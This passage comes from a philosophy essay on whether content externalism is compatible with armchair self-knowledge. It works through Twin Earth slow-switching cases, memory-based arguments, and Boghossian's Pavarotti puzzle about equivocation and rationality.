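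Some epistemologists conclude from this that a knower has to rule out only the *relevant* alternatives to what she believes. Façades are relevant only where there are many of them. If the same goes for thoughts, the argument doesn't threaten nearly everyone's knowledge of their own thoughts, since people are not in fact secretly taken to other planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Ted Warfield, among others. Warfield (1992) also argues that Oscar's case shows at most that if externalism is true, a person *could* lack armchair knowledge of her thoughts, whereas incompatibilists need to show that she must lack it. Similarly, a district full of façades shows that Henry could fail to know a barn when he sees one, but nobody infers that people never know barns by looking.

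Warfield is right about the logic, but his reply leaves self-knowledge dependent on good luck. According to the encyclopedia, Sanford Goldberg thinks this concedes too much. Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him about the whole outside world and still took himself to know what he was thinking, and many people share that intuition. The intuition is wrong if they could lose their knowledge of their own thoughts because of what some agents did to them at night. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* similarly observes that even the possibility of such a loss would rule out the standard Cartesian picture of how we know our minds.

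Other compatibilists say that which alternatives count as relevant depends on the conversation. Normally a person can find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window. If a sceptic then asks how she knows she isn't dreaming, he raises the standard for saying that she "knows", and she no longer meets it. Talk of secret journeys to Twin Earth might raise the standard for self-knowledge in the same way, but only until people change the subject. This may explain why the argument seems more convincing in a seminar than in everyday life. But it does little to defend Oscar's self-knowledge, because he really has moved, and changing the subject doesn't alter that, just as it wouldn't remove the façades from Henry's district.

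### Chicory, endive and pragmatism

Peter Ludlow argued in 1995 that switches happen in ordinary life, not only in science fiction. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a pair of salad greens whose names are swapped between American and British English. An American who settles in London and can't tell the greens apart may eventually mean by "endive" what her neighbours mean, without noticing the change. Ludlow thinks much of language is like this. For instance, different circles of philosophers use "pragmatism" for different but superficially similar doctrines, and a philosopher who moves between them may end up with beliefs about a different doctrine from the one she used to have in mind.

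If such moves are common, the twin contents are relevant alternatives even for people who have never made one, just as counterfeit coins are a problem even for a shopkeeper whose own coins are all genuine. Warfield answered in 1997 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge would still be compatible, since both could be true in a world with fewer switches. Ludlow replied that it is bad enough if externalists lack such knowledge in the actual world.

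Ludlow has the stronger argument on this point, because facts about other possible worlds do little to reassure people who worry about their own minds. But it isn't clear that he has found many slow switches. A philosopher who visits another department for an afternoon hears "pragmatism" used differently, but on the usual externalist view a visit that short does not change what she means. The American in London does stay long enough, but unlike Oscar, she can discover her mistake by ordering a salad or opening a dictionary. Most of her vocabulary, including "salad", has not changed its meaning. Cases like hers probably cast doubt on some reports about half-understood things without threatening self-reports in general.

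### What Oscar would have believed

So far we have granted that Oscar himself, once he has moved, doesn't know what he is thinking. Gibbons denies even this, as Falvey and Joseph Owens did in 1994. Their argument depends on why Henry doesn't know that it is a barn. His belief is true only by luck, because he would still have believed that it was a barn if he had pointed to a façade.

Gibbons makes the point with a duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are lifelike, a birdwatcher who sees the duck does not know that it is a duck. If they are so crude that she would have recognized any of them at a glance, she does know, even though there are just as many decoys and she has not reasoned her way to excluding them. Gibbons thinks the example shows that knowledge depends on what the person would have believed if the alternative had been true, whether or not she ever considers it.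 He therefore rejects Boghossian's conclusion that the traveller must reason his way to a belief about his own thought, from evidence about his surroundings that he does not have.

To apply this test to Oscar, suppose the agents have moved him several times. He is now back on Earth, using his Earth concept, and he judges "I am thinking that water is wet".

1. Suppose that he had been thinking that twin water is wet instead.
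2. Then the concept he expressed by "water" would have been the concept of twin water.
3. He would have used that same concept in his judgment about what he was thinking.
4. So he would have judged that he was thinking that twin water is wet.
5. That judgment would have been true.

| Actual belief | The alternative | What the person would then have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Henry: "That's a barn" | It is a façade | That it is a barn, which is false |
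| Birdwatcher, with crude decoys: "That's a duck" | It is a decoy | That it is a decoy, which is true |
| Oscar: "I am thinking that water is wet" | He is thinking that twin water is wet | That he is thinking that twin water is wet, which is true |

Philosophers call this a tracking test because a person passes it only if their belief would have followed the truth had the truth been different. Oscar passes it. Burge had made much the same claim, writing that "counterfeit contents logically cannot undermine such self-knowledge" (quoted in Kraay 2002, *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*).

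The third step is the important one. For judgments that make themselves true, it holds because Oscar thinks the thought in the course of judging that he has it. Gibbons supports the step differently, holding that a conscious thought causes a belief that one is having it, and that the belief takes its content from the thought. Similarly, a man walking around his kitchen is looking for *water* because his walking comes from a desire for water, and he need do nothing else. This account also covers thoughts that occur before anyone reflects on them, which Boghossian complained that Burge had left out. But Gibbons admits that he cannot say exactly what kind of causation is required, and he does not claim to explain how Oscar knows that he believes something rather than merely hopes it.

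The tracking test may be too easy to pass. In Nuccetelli's volume, Falvey reports a comparison that Boghossian suggested to him in conversation. A kidnapped man in the trunk of a car says "I am here" and, like the passenger on the night train, is right without knowing where he is. He also passes the tracking test, because if the kidnappers had driven him to York instead of Leeds, he would have used "here" for York and been right again. So a person can pass the test and still be ignorant in an ordinary sense.

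The table also doesn't show that the birdwatcher could have told the alternative apart from her actual situation, while Oscar could not, even though both would have been right about it. A decoy would have looked different to her, so she would have said something different. If Oscar had been thinking about twin water, he would have used the same words and noticed nothing unusual.

How much this matters depends on what knowledge requires, and *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* points out that it is unclear which principle about knowledge the incompatibilist is using. Oscar knows what he is thinking if knowledge only requires that he would not have been wrong, but not if it also requires that he could tell his thought from its twin.

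### Comparing one thought with another

Falvey and Owens use the term *comparative knowledge of content* for what Oscar lacks, the ability to tell whether one thought has the same content as another actual or possible thought. They concede that if externalism is true, people in Oscar's position cannot have this knowledge from the armchair, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists now generally concede this too. But Falvey and Owens deny that Oscar needs comparative knowledge to know that he is thinking that water is wet.

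Owens (1992), in *Psychophysical supervenience*, had already attacked the assumption that a rational person can always tell, without knowing anything about the outside world, whether two of her attitudes are the same or different. He thinks this assumption underlies many arguments for the view that a person's psychological states depend only on what is inside her. If he is right, an incompatibilist who simply assumes that people have this ability is relying on a claim that externalists have independent reason to reject.

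In another everyday case, a woman in Ohio who has often bought endive reads in a British cookbook that chicory is bitter. She wonders whether this is the same thought she already has about endive. She can't settle the question by reflection and has to look it up. It would be strange to conclude that, until she looks it up, she doesn't know what she is thinking when she thinks that endive is bitter.

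This is good evidence that people can know a thought without being able to compare it with every other. But it doesn't fully answer the argument, because the woman has two words and knows there is a question to ask. Oscar has one word for two contents, so nothing prompts him to ask whether they are the same, and if asked, he would confidently give the wrong answer. This mistake could seriously mislead him if he combined the two contents in his reasoning. It is much less clear that he needs to make any comparison just to report what he is thinking now.

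### When Oscar learns about the switches

Goldberg developed a version of the argument in which Oscar does have a reason to compare. The agents tell him that they have moved him between the planets several times, leaving him for years each time, but not which planet he is on now or when he last moved. When Oscar then says "I am thinking that water is delicious", he realizes that he might be reporting a thought about either of two liquids, and he has nothing to help him decide which.

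Goldberg relies on the principle, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, that a person does not know the content of her assertion or belief if she recognizes that it has more than one relevant interpretation and has no basis for choosing between them. Unlike another of Boghossian's arguments, this one requires no assumptions about memory, because it concerns only what Oscar is thinking now.

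Brueckner replied in 1999 that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge, which compatibilists had already given up. He can still know that he is thinking that water is delicious. Goldberg answered that Brueckner had overlooked the fact that Oscar knows the alternative is relevant, and that even a defender of relevant alternatives should require him to exclude an alternative he knows to be relevant. Brueckner published a further rebuttal the next year. In *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content* (2000), Goldberg argued more generally that a justified and true judgment about one's present thought is not yet knowledge of its content.

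If someone told Henry about the façades, he ought to stop believing that he was looking at a barn, because his belief might well be false. The confession gives Oscar no such reason to withdraw his judgment, since he can work out for himself that it is true whether he is on Earth or Twin Earth, and this favors Brueckner.

But Goldberg is right that the confession reveals a kind of ignorance. A speaker who uses an ordinary ambiguous word can usually say which meaning she has in mind. Someone who says "I'm thinking about the bank" can add that she means the riverbank. Oscar cannot do this, because if he adds that he means the stuff that falls as rain and comes out of the tap, his description fits H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

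Goldberg thinks that if externalism is true, people can lose armchair self-knowledge when they seriously entertain certain sceptical possibilities. This is enough to upset the Cartesian intuition that such a loss is impossible. He does not think his version of the argument shows that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are incompatible in general.

### Does the sceptic undermine her own argument?

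Gary Ebbs thinks that nobody can coherently use slow switching to doubt her own thoughts. He and Brueckner argued about this for years and collected the exchange in *Debating Self-Knowledge*. Brueckner, who defended Oscar against Goldberg, here sides with the sceptic, at least in holding that her worry is coherent.

Suppose a sceptic, Clara, says that for all she can tell without empirical investigation, she herself has been switched. On the encyclopedia's reconstruction, she must accept three claims.

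1. If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "water is delicious" expresses the thought that twin water is delicious.
2. If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is delicious" expresses the thought that water is delicious.
3. I cannot know from the armchair which of these thoughts it expresses.

Clara uses the words "water is delicious" at the end of the second claim. If the third claim is true, she doesn't know, without empirical investigation, what thought those words express there, so she doesn't know what thought the second claim expresses either. Ebbs argues that she can hardly be justified in accepting a claim if she doesn't know what it is.

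Brueckner's first reply was that Clara can see that the second claim is true without knowing which thought it expresses. Whatever "water" means when she uses it, her sentence "water is delicious" expresses the thought that water is delicious. Ebbs responded by describing what he calls weird worlds. In one of them, "water" means H2O, as it does here, but Clara's word "Earth" is a name for Twin Earth. There, her second claim means that if she is on Twin Earth, her sentence is about H2O, which is false. She can't rule out by reflection alone that she is in such a world, so she can't be sure that the second claim is true.

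Brueckner then offered a dilemma. If Clara's sentence expresses the thought she takes it to express, her second claim is true and the argument stands. If it doesn't, she has a false belief about her own thought and so lacks knowledge of it anyway. Ebbs answered that this dilemma removes her reason for the third claim. She thought that her sentence might express a different thought only because she accepted the first two claims, and she has now admitted that the second might be false. According to Brueckner and Ebbs, Ebbs holds more broadly that anyone who raises a doubt must take for granted that she is competent with the words she uses to raise it, and that this already commits her to some empirical beliefs.

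Ebbs's argument is strong against Clara, who has to use her own words while doubting what they mean. It is much weaker against Oscar, because someone else can describe his situation. A chemist who knows both planets and has followed Oscar's travels can say which liquid he is thinking about, and that he cannot tell it from the other, without doubting the meaning of any word she uses. Incompatibilists who reject externalism can also reply that they are only working out what externalism implies, and that if the result is incoherent, that is a problem for externalists.

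### What Oscar can report

T. Parent, in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks* (2015), argues that accounts like Burge's show how a person can know *that* she is thinking that "water is wet", but not how she can know *what* she is thinking. Whether someone counts as knowing what something is often depends on why the question is asked. A customer who can name the wine in her glass knows what she is drinking for a waiter's purposes, but not for those of a chemist checking whether it has been adulterated. Similarly, Parent thinks that Oscar can answer "I am thinking that water is wet" if a sceptic challenges him to name one thing he knows for certain, but that he has no answer if the question is whether his thought is about water or twin water.

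Oscar's report is true, and not by luck, since it would have changed along with his thought. He can repeat it to his neighbours on Twin Earth, who will understand him correctly once his word means what theirs does. But he can't tell by reflection alone that the liquid he is thinking about is XYZ, or that he would have meant something else by the same words years ago.

The chemist can supply both of these facts, so she is better informed than Oscar about which liquid he means by "water". But she still has to ask him what he is thinking, because she can't work out from her knowledge of the two planets whether he is thinking about water at this moment.

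## Memory and reasoning after an unnoticed switch

Suppose the chemist asks Oscar what he was thinking one morning years ago, when he still lived on Earth and was standing beside a lake. Oscar remembers the morning clearly and says, "I was thinking that water is wet." On Burge's account, Oscar knew at the time that he was thinking this. But if "water" means twin water whenever he uses it now, his answer is false, because he hadn't yet come across twin water and couldn't have been thinking about it.

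In 1989 Boghossian used this kind of case to argue that Oscar didn't know what he was thinking even on Earth. Three years later he described another problem, in which a traveller combines a memory from Earth with a belief from Twin Earth and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The most attractive reply to the argument about memory makes the problem about reasoning harder to avoid.

### The memory argument

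Kraay gives the argument in a form that Ludlow worked out in 1995. Applied to Oscar, it runs as follows.

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew before the move.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know now that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So he did not know it then.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Boghossian regards premise 1 as a platitude. In a passage quoted in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, he writes that if a person S doesn't know today what he supposedly knew yesterday, "either S has forgotten or he never knew". Premise 2 is part of the story, since the agents moved Oscar in his sleep but did nothing to his brain. Premise 3 follows if the concept of twin water has replaced his concept of water, because he then can't think about water, and so can't think that he once thought about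 it. Judgments that make themselves true can't help him, because they cover only what he is thinking now.

If the argument works, it affects many more people than Oscar, including those who are never secretly moved to another planet. Suppose his sister stood next to him at the lake thinking the same thing, and nobody ever moved her. It is hard to believe that she knew what she was thinking and he didn't, just because of what some agents would do to him years later. So she presumably didn't know either.

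### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Premise 1 is not quite a platitude, because a person can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, a woman knows that her train leaves at nine until a practical joker in a guard's uniform tells her the timetable has changed. She still remembers the time it gave, but she no longer knows when her train leaves, because she now has good reason to doubt the timetable. Boghossian could restrict the premise to people who have received no misleading evidence. It would still apply to Oscar, who has received none.

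In 1997, Brueckner described a way to lose knowledge that doesn't depend on misleading evidence. In his example, repeated switches cause a traveller to lose the concept of chicory and later regain it. The traveller then says, "I remember that I was thinking that chicory is bitter", and this is true. Brueckner counts it as a memory but not as knowledge, because the traveller cannot rule out the relevant alternative that someone has switched him. Kraay objects that the traveller lacked the concept in between, so it is hard to see what makes the statement a memory and not just a lucky truth about the past. Brueckner admits that the causal link is unusual.

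Brueckner also denied premise 2, arguing that losing the concept needed to recall a thought *is* forgetting it. Kraay thinks this uses "forget" too broadly. If a botched lobotomy destroys much of what a patient knew, we don't say he has merely forgotten it. We also tend to blame people for forgetting, but not for memory failures beyond their control. Kraay concludes that forgetting is only one kind of memory failure and that Oscar suffers from another.

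Kraay may be right about the word, but the distinction is at least as damaging to Boghossian as to Brueckner. De Sá Pereira (2016) explains in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* that Sven Bernecker, a philosopher of memory, uses a similar distinction to diagnose the argument. A person forgets in the *narrow* sense if he loses information because of something in his brain, and in the *wide* sense if a change in his surroundings replaces the concepts he needs. If "forgotten" includes wide forgetting, premise 2 is false, because Oscar has lost his concept of water. If it means only narrow forgetting, premise 1 is false, because Oscar can lose knowledge without forgetting anything in that sense.

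Bernecker also shows that the same reasoning would lead to an unacceptable conclusion. If we replace "know" with "truly represent", the premises are that Oscar has forgotten nothing and that he cannot now truly represent what he thought by the lake. It follows that he never truly represented it. In Bernecker's words, "What cannot be remembered wasn't thought." This is unacceptable because Oscar had his thought that morning, whatever happened to him later.

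Bernecker's reply rests on a general view of memory. *Remembering Memory* (Bernecker 2025) contrasts it with the standard view that to remember something is to know it. He thinks remembering requires the right kind of causal connection to an earlier representation, but not knowledge, belief or justification. The content of the memory need only be similar to the earlier content. On this view, a person can lose knowledge he once had without forgetting anything.

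These replies defeat the memory argument even if Oscar loses his old concept. In that case, though, he no longer knows what he was thinking by the lake, although he knew at the time and doesn't realize he has lost this knowledge. This is compatible with first-person authority, which covers only present states. But if Ludlow is right that people often switch between linguistic communities without noticing, they may also have lost knowledge of many of their past thoughts.

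### Does memory keep the old content?

Ludlow himself replied in 1995 that externalists should apply their theory to memory as well. On his view, a person's surroundings when she recalls something determine what she recalls, just as they determine the content of her other thoughts. Philosophers now call this view presentist externalism. Its rival, pastist externalism, holds that her original surroundings determine the content of the memory.

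On the presentist view, Oscar now recalls that he was thinking that *twin* water is wet. Hofmann objected that this memory is false and that memory would become "an empty, absurd faculty" if it could not bring back the thoughts people once had. Ludlow answered that no memory turns from true to false, because a new memory replaces the old one and is just as reliable in the new surroundings. Bernecker, who agreed with Ludlow at the time, wrote that memory's job is to provide information about the past relative to the present environment, not to replay recorded contents.

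Kraay points out that Oscar can reliably judge whether twin water is wet and still be wrong about what he was thinking. In 1999 Ludlow conceded that such memories can be literally false but argued that they are useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will believe on Twin Earth that people can drown in twin water, and that belief could save his life. This is a good point about general knowledge, but the chemist asked Oscar what he was thinking, and a false memory doesn't correctly answer her question, even if it is useful.

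In 1998, Burge replied differently, rejecting the assumption that the new concept replaces the old one. He wrote that "cohabitation was always the assumed case". Oscar has both concepts, and *preservative memory* keeps the content of his earlier thought, and the attitude he took to it, through a causal connection with that thought. So what he recalls depends on what he was thinking then, not on where he is now. Memory makes the old content part of his present judgment, much as the thought that water is wet is part of the judgment "I am thinking that water is wet". Oscar therefore doesn't have to pick out the old content or compare it with the new one. When he says that he was thinking that water is wet, he is talking about water and he is right, so premise 3 is false.

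| View | What happens when Oscar tries to recall his thought | Reply to the memory argument |
|---|---|---|
| The new concept replaces the old, and present surroundings fix what he recalls (Ludlow, early Bernecker) | He recalls it, falsely, as a thought about twin water | He has lost knowledge but not through any fault in his brain |
| The new concept replaces the old, and past surroundings fix what he recalls (later Bernecker) | He can no longer recall the thought | He has forgotten it in the wide sense |
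| The new concept joins the old, and past surroundings fix what he recalls (Burge) | He recalls it, correctly, as a thought about water | He still knows what he was thinking |

Gibbons supports Burge by observing that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. Boghossian assumed in 1989 that the new concept replaces the old one only because that was the convention, and he said the alternative was more interesting. Ludlow objected that memory, as Burge describes it, would preserve a thought Oscar can no longer have, since Oscar's present surroundings determine his present thoughts. But as Kraay replies, Burge doesn't accept that Oscar's present surroundings determine all of his present thoughts.

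Michael Tye raises a better objection. Oscar defers to other people about what counts as water. If someone asks him what he means by the word, he will point to a glass of twin water or send the questioner to a Twin Earth chemist, which suggests that he has only his new community's concept.

Jane Heal thinks interpreting what Oscar means is harder than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her reasoning to Oscar's remark that he drinks only water these days but long ago used to drink water with gin in it. He seems to use "water" in the same sense throughout. An interpreter will conclude that both uses are about twin water if she starts with what he drinks now, but about water if she starts with the memory, and it is unclear why either starting point should take priority. It is also hard to say when the switch is complete. Asked in his first few days what he means by "water",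 Oscar might mention both last week's bath and the glass in front of him. Heal suggests that the switch is complete when samples he remembers from the new planet have become his standard for what counts as water.

Goldberg proposes some tentative rules. Normally, we should interpret Oscar by his present surroundings. This default may give way if he means to report a particular event and the event took place on Earth, especially if he would reject the Twin Earth interpretation on learning about the switch. Oscar's report about the lake fits this exception. If the chemist told him everything, he would surely say he had been thinking about the stuff in that lake, not the stuff in his glass. Pointing to the glass doesn't settle what he means when he recalls the lake, because it shows only what he means when he talks about his surroundings. Goldberg's default or Falvey's broader concept may fit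 better for a general belief that he owes to both planets, such as that plants need water.

In his 2016 paper, de Sá Pereira defends the presentist view with an example from his own life. When he was a child, people around him used "ounce" for what they took to be a single species of big cat, and he once followed the tracks of a "brown ounce" into the forest. At college he learned that these cats were of two species, jaguars and pumas. Years later he pointed to a jaguar at the zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal, except that it was entirely brown. This was an ordinary mistake, since he had followed a puma, and it doesn't show that his old thought had acquired a new content. The words "that animal" refer to a jaguar because he was pointing at one. He had never seen the animal he tracked, but he correctly remembered learning that it was brown, which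 could have helped him correct himself.

De Sá Pereira and Bernecker later gave up the presentist view. In his book on memory, Bernecker holds that the content of a memory depends on the person's past surroundings. De Sá Pereira says in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2019) that he no longer accepts "the Orwellian view that the present determines the past".

### Evidence from psychology

Burge thinks memory normally preserves old contents, while Ludlow thinks they fade after a switch. Kraay observes that these are empirical claims and that neither philosopher supports his with scientific evidence.

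In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Jay Richardson similarly claims that both the memory argument and its critics have overlooked what scientists know about memory. The journal article of the same name sets out elements of a theory of what episodic memories (memories of particular events in one's own past) represent, and uses them to answer the memory argument and defend externalism. Richardson also claims that an approach based on memory science promises to replace purely a priori treatments of slow switching and offers a new view of how theories of memory relate to theories of self-knowledge.

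Psychologists have no slow-switching experiments, as de Sá Pereira notes, but they do have evidence about how people recall things. Bernecker mentions Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work, in which people altered a story called "The War of the Ghosts" when they retold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes episodic memory as generative, meaning it produces new content, though this does not generally make the memory false.

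Such evidence counts against the idea that memory stores a thought and retrieves it unchanged, so Burge cannot assume that contents survive for decades. But Oscar could piece together his memory of the lake from fragments, get the weather wrong and still be remembering a lake full of water. To say whether he is, we need to know how the memory is connected with that morning, which psychologists can investigate, and whether that connection determines the memory's content, which requires a philosophical theory of content.

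### The Pavarotti inference

If Burge is right, Oscar has two concepts where he thinks he has one. Ludlow tried to build an argument on this in 1999. Suppose Oscar falls into some twin water, thinks that water is wet, and remembers thinking the same thing that morning by the lake. He concludes that he has had this thought at least twice. If his memory has preserved the old content, he has had one such thought about each liquid, and his reasoning is bad although it looks good. Kraay answers that reasoning often looks better than it is. For example, someone who sees Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning may conclude that he has seen two stars, not knowing that both are Venus.

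Boghossian had already developed a more troubling example. His traveller is called Peter, but Oscar can take his place. On Earth, Oscar once saw Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo. He has followed opera ever since, but for years he has been reading interviews with Twin Pavarotti and buying Twin Pavarotti's albums. One day he reasons as follows, in much the same form as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*.

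1. Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. The singer at last night's concert was Pavarotti.
3. So the singer at last night's concert once swam in Lake Taupo.

| Line | Where the thought comes from | Whom it is about | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A memory of Earth | Pavarotti | Yes |
| 2 | A performance on Twin Earth | Twin Pavarotti | Yes |
| 3 | Lines 1 and 2 | Twin Pavarotti, the singer he heard | No |

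Let *a* be Pavarotti, *b* Twin Pavarotti and *s* the singer Oscar heard, and let F mean "once swam in Lake Taupo". Oscar thinks he is reasoning like this:

F*a*; *s* = *a*; therefore F*s*.

That is valid, but what he is actually doing is this:

F*a*; *s* = *b*; therefore F*s*.

This argument is invalid because the premises don't establish that *a* and *b* are the same person. Oscar has committed the fallacy of equivocation by using one name with two contents.

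Oscar could not find his mistake however long he thought about "Pavarotti", but people can find ordinary equivocations by thinking about the words involved. In a textbook example that Roy Sorensen discusses, someone argues that since a thing's end is its perfection, and death is the end of life, death must be life's perfection. Anyone who thinks about the word "end" can see that it means a goal in the first premise and a final event in the second.

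Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true.

- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Oscar cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
- Oscar is fully rational.

Boghossian defends the claim about rational people by distinguishing between lacking information and mishandling it. If scientists secretly put a man's brain in a vat last night, he will be wrong about nearly everything around him this morning, but he isn't irrational to believe that he is in bed. We call people irrational when they mishandle the information they have, and the clearest sign of this has traditionally been believing a plain contradiction or drawing a plainly invalid conclusion. In *The transparency of mental content revisited*, Boghossian (2010) argues that externalism blurs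 the distinction, because Oscar seems to have made a reasoning error even though he lacks only a fact about his travels.

An externalist might think that names are a special case. People can easily believe of the same apple, seen twice, that it is wholesome and that it isn't, and nobody thinks them irrational for it. Perhaps beliefs about named individuals should also be left out when we judge how rational someone is. Boghossian (2014), in his *Reply to Otero*, grants that this would be a fairly cheap solution, since most of science can do without proper names. But he has a second version of the example with "water" in it:

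1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

If line 1 expresses a belief about Twin Earth's liquid and line 2 expresses a memory of Earth, Oscar has equivocated again, even though his conclusion is true. We can't ignore general words like "water" when we judge people's reasoning, because almost all reasoning uses them.

### Does Oscar really equivocate?

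One way to defend Oscar's reasoning is to deny that his words change meaning partway through the argument. If the new concepts have replaced the old ones, as Tye holds, "Pavarotti" refers to Twin Pavarotti in every line. The argument is then valid, but its first premise is false because Twin Pavarotti never swam in Lake Taupo. Oscar has made a factual error, like someone who saw Plácido Domingo swimming and remembers it as Pavarotti. Treating Oscar's memory as false is a serious drawback if he remembers Pavarotti's swim perfectly well.

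De Sá Pereira's 2016 paper supports the same result with a principle from the logician David Kaplan, that we should evaluate an argument's premises and conclusion in a single context. If a man reasons at two o'clock that it is raining now, so he will stay at home, his argument does not become invalid when the rain stops at six. But this principle doesn't settle which singer Oscar's memory is about, because Burge can agree that Oscar does all his reasoning on Twin Earth and still hold that one of the thoughts he uses there has kept its content from Earth.

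Burge answers that memory plays a special part in reasoning by keeping the content the same from one line to the next. Later uses of a word take their meaning from the first, much as "he" takes its meaning from "Pavarotti" in "Pavarotti got out of the lake and he was cold". So although Oscar has two concepts, he uses only one of them in any given argument.

Boghossian, following Jessica Brown, objects that the meaning then depends on the order in which Oscar happens to think of the premises, as the "water" version illustrates.

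| What Oscar thinks of first | What "water" means throughout | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| His memory that Pavarotti once floated on water | Water | Valid, with true premises |
| His belief, formed on Twin Earth, that whoever floats on water gets wet | Twin water | Valid, but Pavarotti never floated on twin water |

Oscar would notice no difference between the two. In *Dangerous Liaisons*, de Sá Pereira concludes that even if Burge has removed the equivocation, Oscar doesn't know which of two arguments he is making. People also form beliefs separately and combine them only later, so it isn't obvious that either premise should take its meaning from the other. Burge's account works best for a single train of thought in which a person deliberately carries a premise forward. In the Pavarotti case, Oscar has an old memory and a new belief that were formed separately, and it seems more natural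 to say he confuses two people.

Robert Stalnaker questions whether there is a fact about what Oscar means that doesn't depend on who is describing him and why. To explain why Oscar greets Twin Pavarotti like an old acquaintance, we may say he believes Twin Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo, but if we want to know what he saw on holiday, we may say he remembers Pavarotti. On this view, we should choose a description that makes sense of his reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, one objection is that the view is circular, since describing someone's thoughts is itself a thought with a content. The view would also make it hard to say that Oscar knows what he is thinking, since what he is thinking would vary with other people's purposes.

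### A hidden false premise

Other philosophers think that Oscar's argument has a third premise, that the singer he remembers is the singer he heard. With this premise, the argument is valid:

F*a*; *s* = *b*; *a* = *b*; therefore F*s*.

The added premise is false, but Oscar has every reason to accept it. Stalnaker gives a more ordinary example. A man looking at a harbour sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another and takes them for parts of a single ship. He thinks "This ship is an aircraft carrier" about the first, "This ship is British" about the second, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker says the man presupposes that the two ships are one.

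This seems right about the man at the harbour, who would understand at once if someone told him he was looking at two ships. Boghossian doubts that it can be right about Oscar, especially in the "water" version. Oscar doesn't know that he has two concepts, so he can't deliberately form the thought that twin water is water. If he formed it by accident, he would believe he had thought only that water is water. Usually a person who has two concepts can combine them as she likes. Someone with the concepts of coriander and diamond can even ask whether coriander is diamond, but Oscar can't ask whether water is twin water.

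Stalnaker replies that people can presuppose things they have never considered, just by failing to recognise that they might be false. Boghossian answers that this makes it too easy to excuse bad reasoning. Suppose he offered an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, without realising that it depended on a conjecture he had never thought about. We wouldn't say that he had presupposed the conjecture merely because someone could have taught him to accept it. Brown also raises the threat of a regress. If Oscar needs a tacit assumption to connect his two concepts, he may need another to connect the concepts in that assumption with the ones in his premises. T. Parent, who defends the tacit assumption, accepts the regress but denies that it is vicious.

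Mikkel Gerken avoids attributing an extra thought to Oscar. On his account, Oscar exercises a competence when he treats the two concepts as one. This competence normally leads to the truth, so Oscar can gain some warrant even for his false conclusion. His account seems closer to ordinary reasoning. When Anna thinks that lead is poisonous and that her pipes are lead, she doesn't also think that the lead in the first thought is the lead in the second. She just goes on using the same concept. Oscar reasons in the same way, but he is unknowingly using two concepts.

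### Can a rational person reason invalidly?

If Oscar does equivocate, either he isn't fully rational or a rational person can't always avoid simple fallacies by reflection. Sorensen and Paulo Faria choose the first option. They think being rational, like being moral, can be partly a matter of luck, and that Oscar has been unlucky.

Sorensen compares Oscar with someone who reasons, "Here it is hot; here it is humid; therefore here it is hot and humid." Suppose a passenger on a night train thinks the first thought in one town, dozes off without noticing, and thinks the second in another. Even someone who isn't an externalist about "water" can agree that the passenger has made a mistake he couldn't have detected by thinking about his words. De Sá Pereira replies that "here" is a poor model for "water", because "here" has the same meaning everywhere and picks out different places, whereas "water"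 means different things on the two planets. Boghossian could therefore accept the passenger's mistake and still insist that reflection should reveal the meaning of "water". But the example shows that a careful person's reasoning can go wrong because of where he is.

It still sounds wrong to call the passenger irrational. He hasn't been careless, and he would withdraw his conclusion if someone told him the train had moved. Oscar would do the same if he learned about Twin Pavarotti.

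Mark Sainsbury and Tye therefore hold that Oscar is rational and reject the claim that a rational person can always detect a simple fallacy by reflection. They imagine someone who hears the argument that all reindeer have four legs and Rudolph is a reindeer, so Rudolph has four legs. Unknown to the hearer, the speaker uses "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a man in the conclusion. The hearer is wrong to think the argument valid, but if he has good reason to believe the name refers to only one individual, it would be odd of him not to accept the conclusion.

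Boghossian takes Sainsbury and Tye to be saying that Oscar is rational if he either avoids fallacies or rationally believes that he has committed none. They include the first alternative because they accept that people can reason rationally without beliefs about their own reasoning. Boghossian is wary of this account's either-or form and of its appeal to beliefs about one's own reasoning. He also asks what rationality consists in, if it doesn't even require people to follow the basic principles of logic in simple cases.

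Externalists can give a simpler answer, that rationality requires people to avoid the fallacies they could detect by thinking carefully about the information they have. The man who concludes that death is the perfection of life fails this test because he could find his mistake by thinking, whereas Oscar passes because he would need more information to find his. This answer keeps Boghossian's distinction between mishandling information and lacking it, but it no longer equates mishandling information with invalid reasoning or lacking it with false premises, since a person can reason invalidly because he lacks information. Most externalists already accept that people cannot always compare the contents of their thoughts by reflection, so they should not be surprised that people cannot always tell by reflection whether their reasoning is valid.

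In his 2014 reply, Boghossian mentions another explanation of why Oscar is rational, one that opponents of externalism can offer. Oscar's argument is valid in a narrow sense that considers only the form of his thoughts, not what they are about. If we judged rationality by this kind of validity, Oscar would not be irrational. But an externalist could also say that Oscar follows a good pattern of reasoning, while denying that the pattern determines what he is thinking about.

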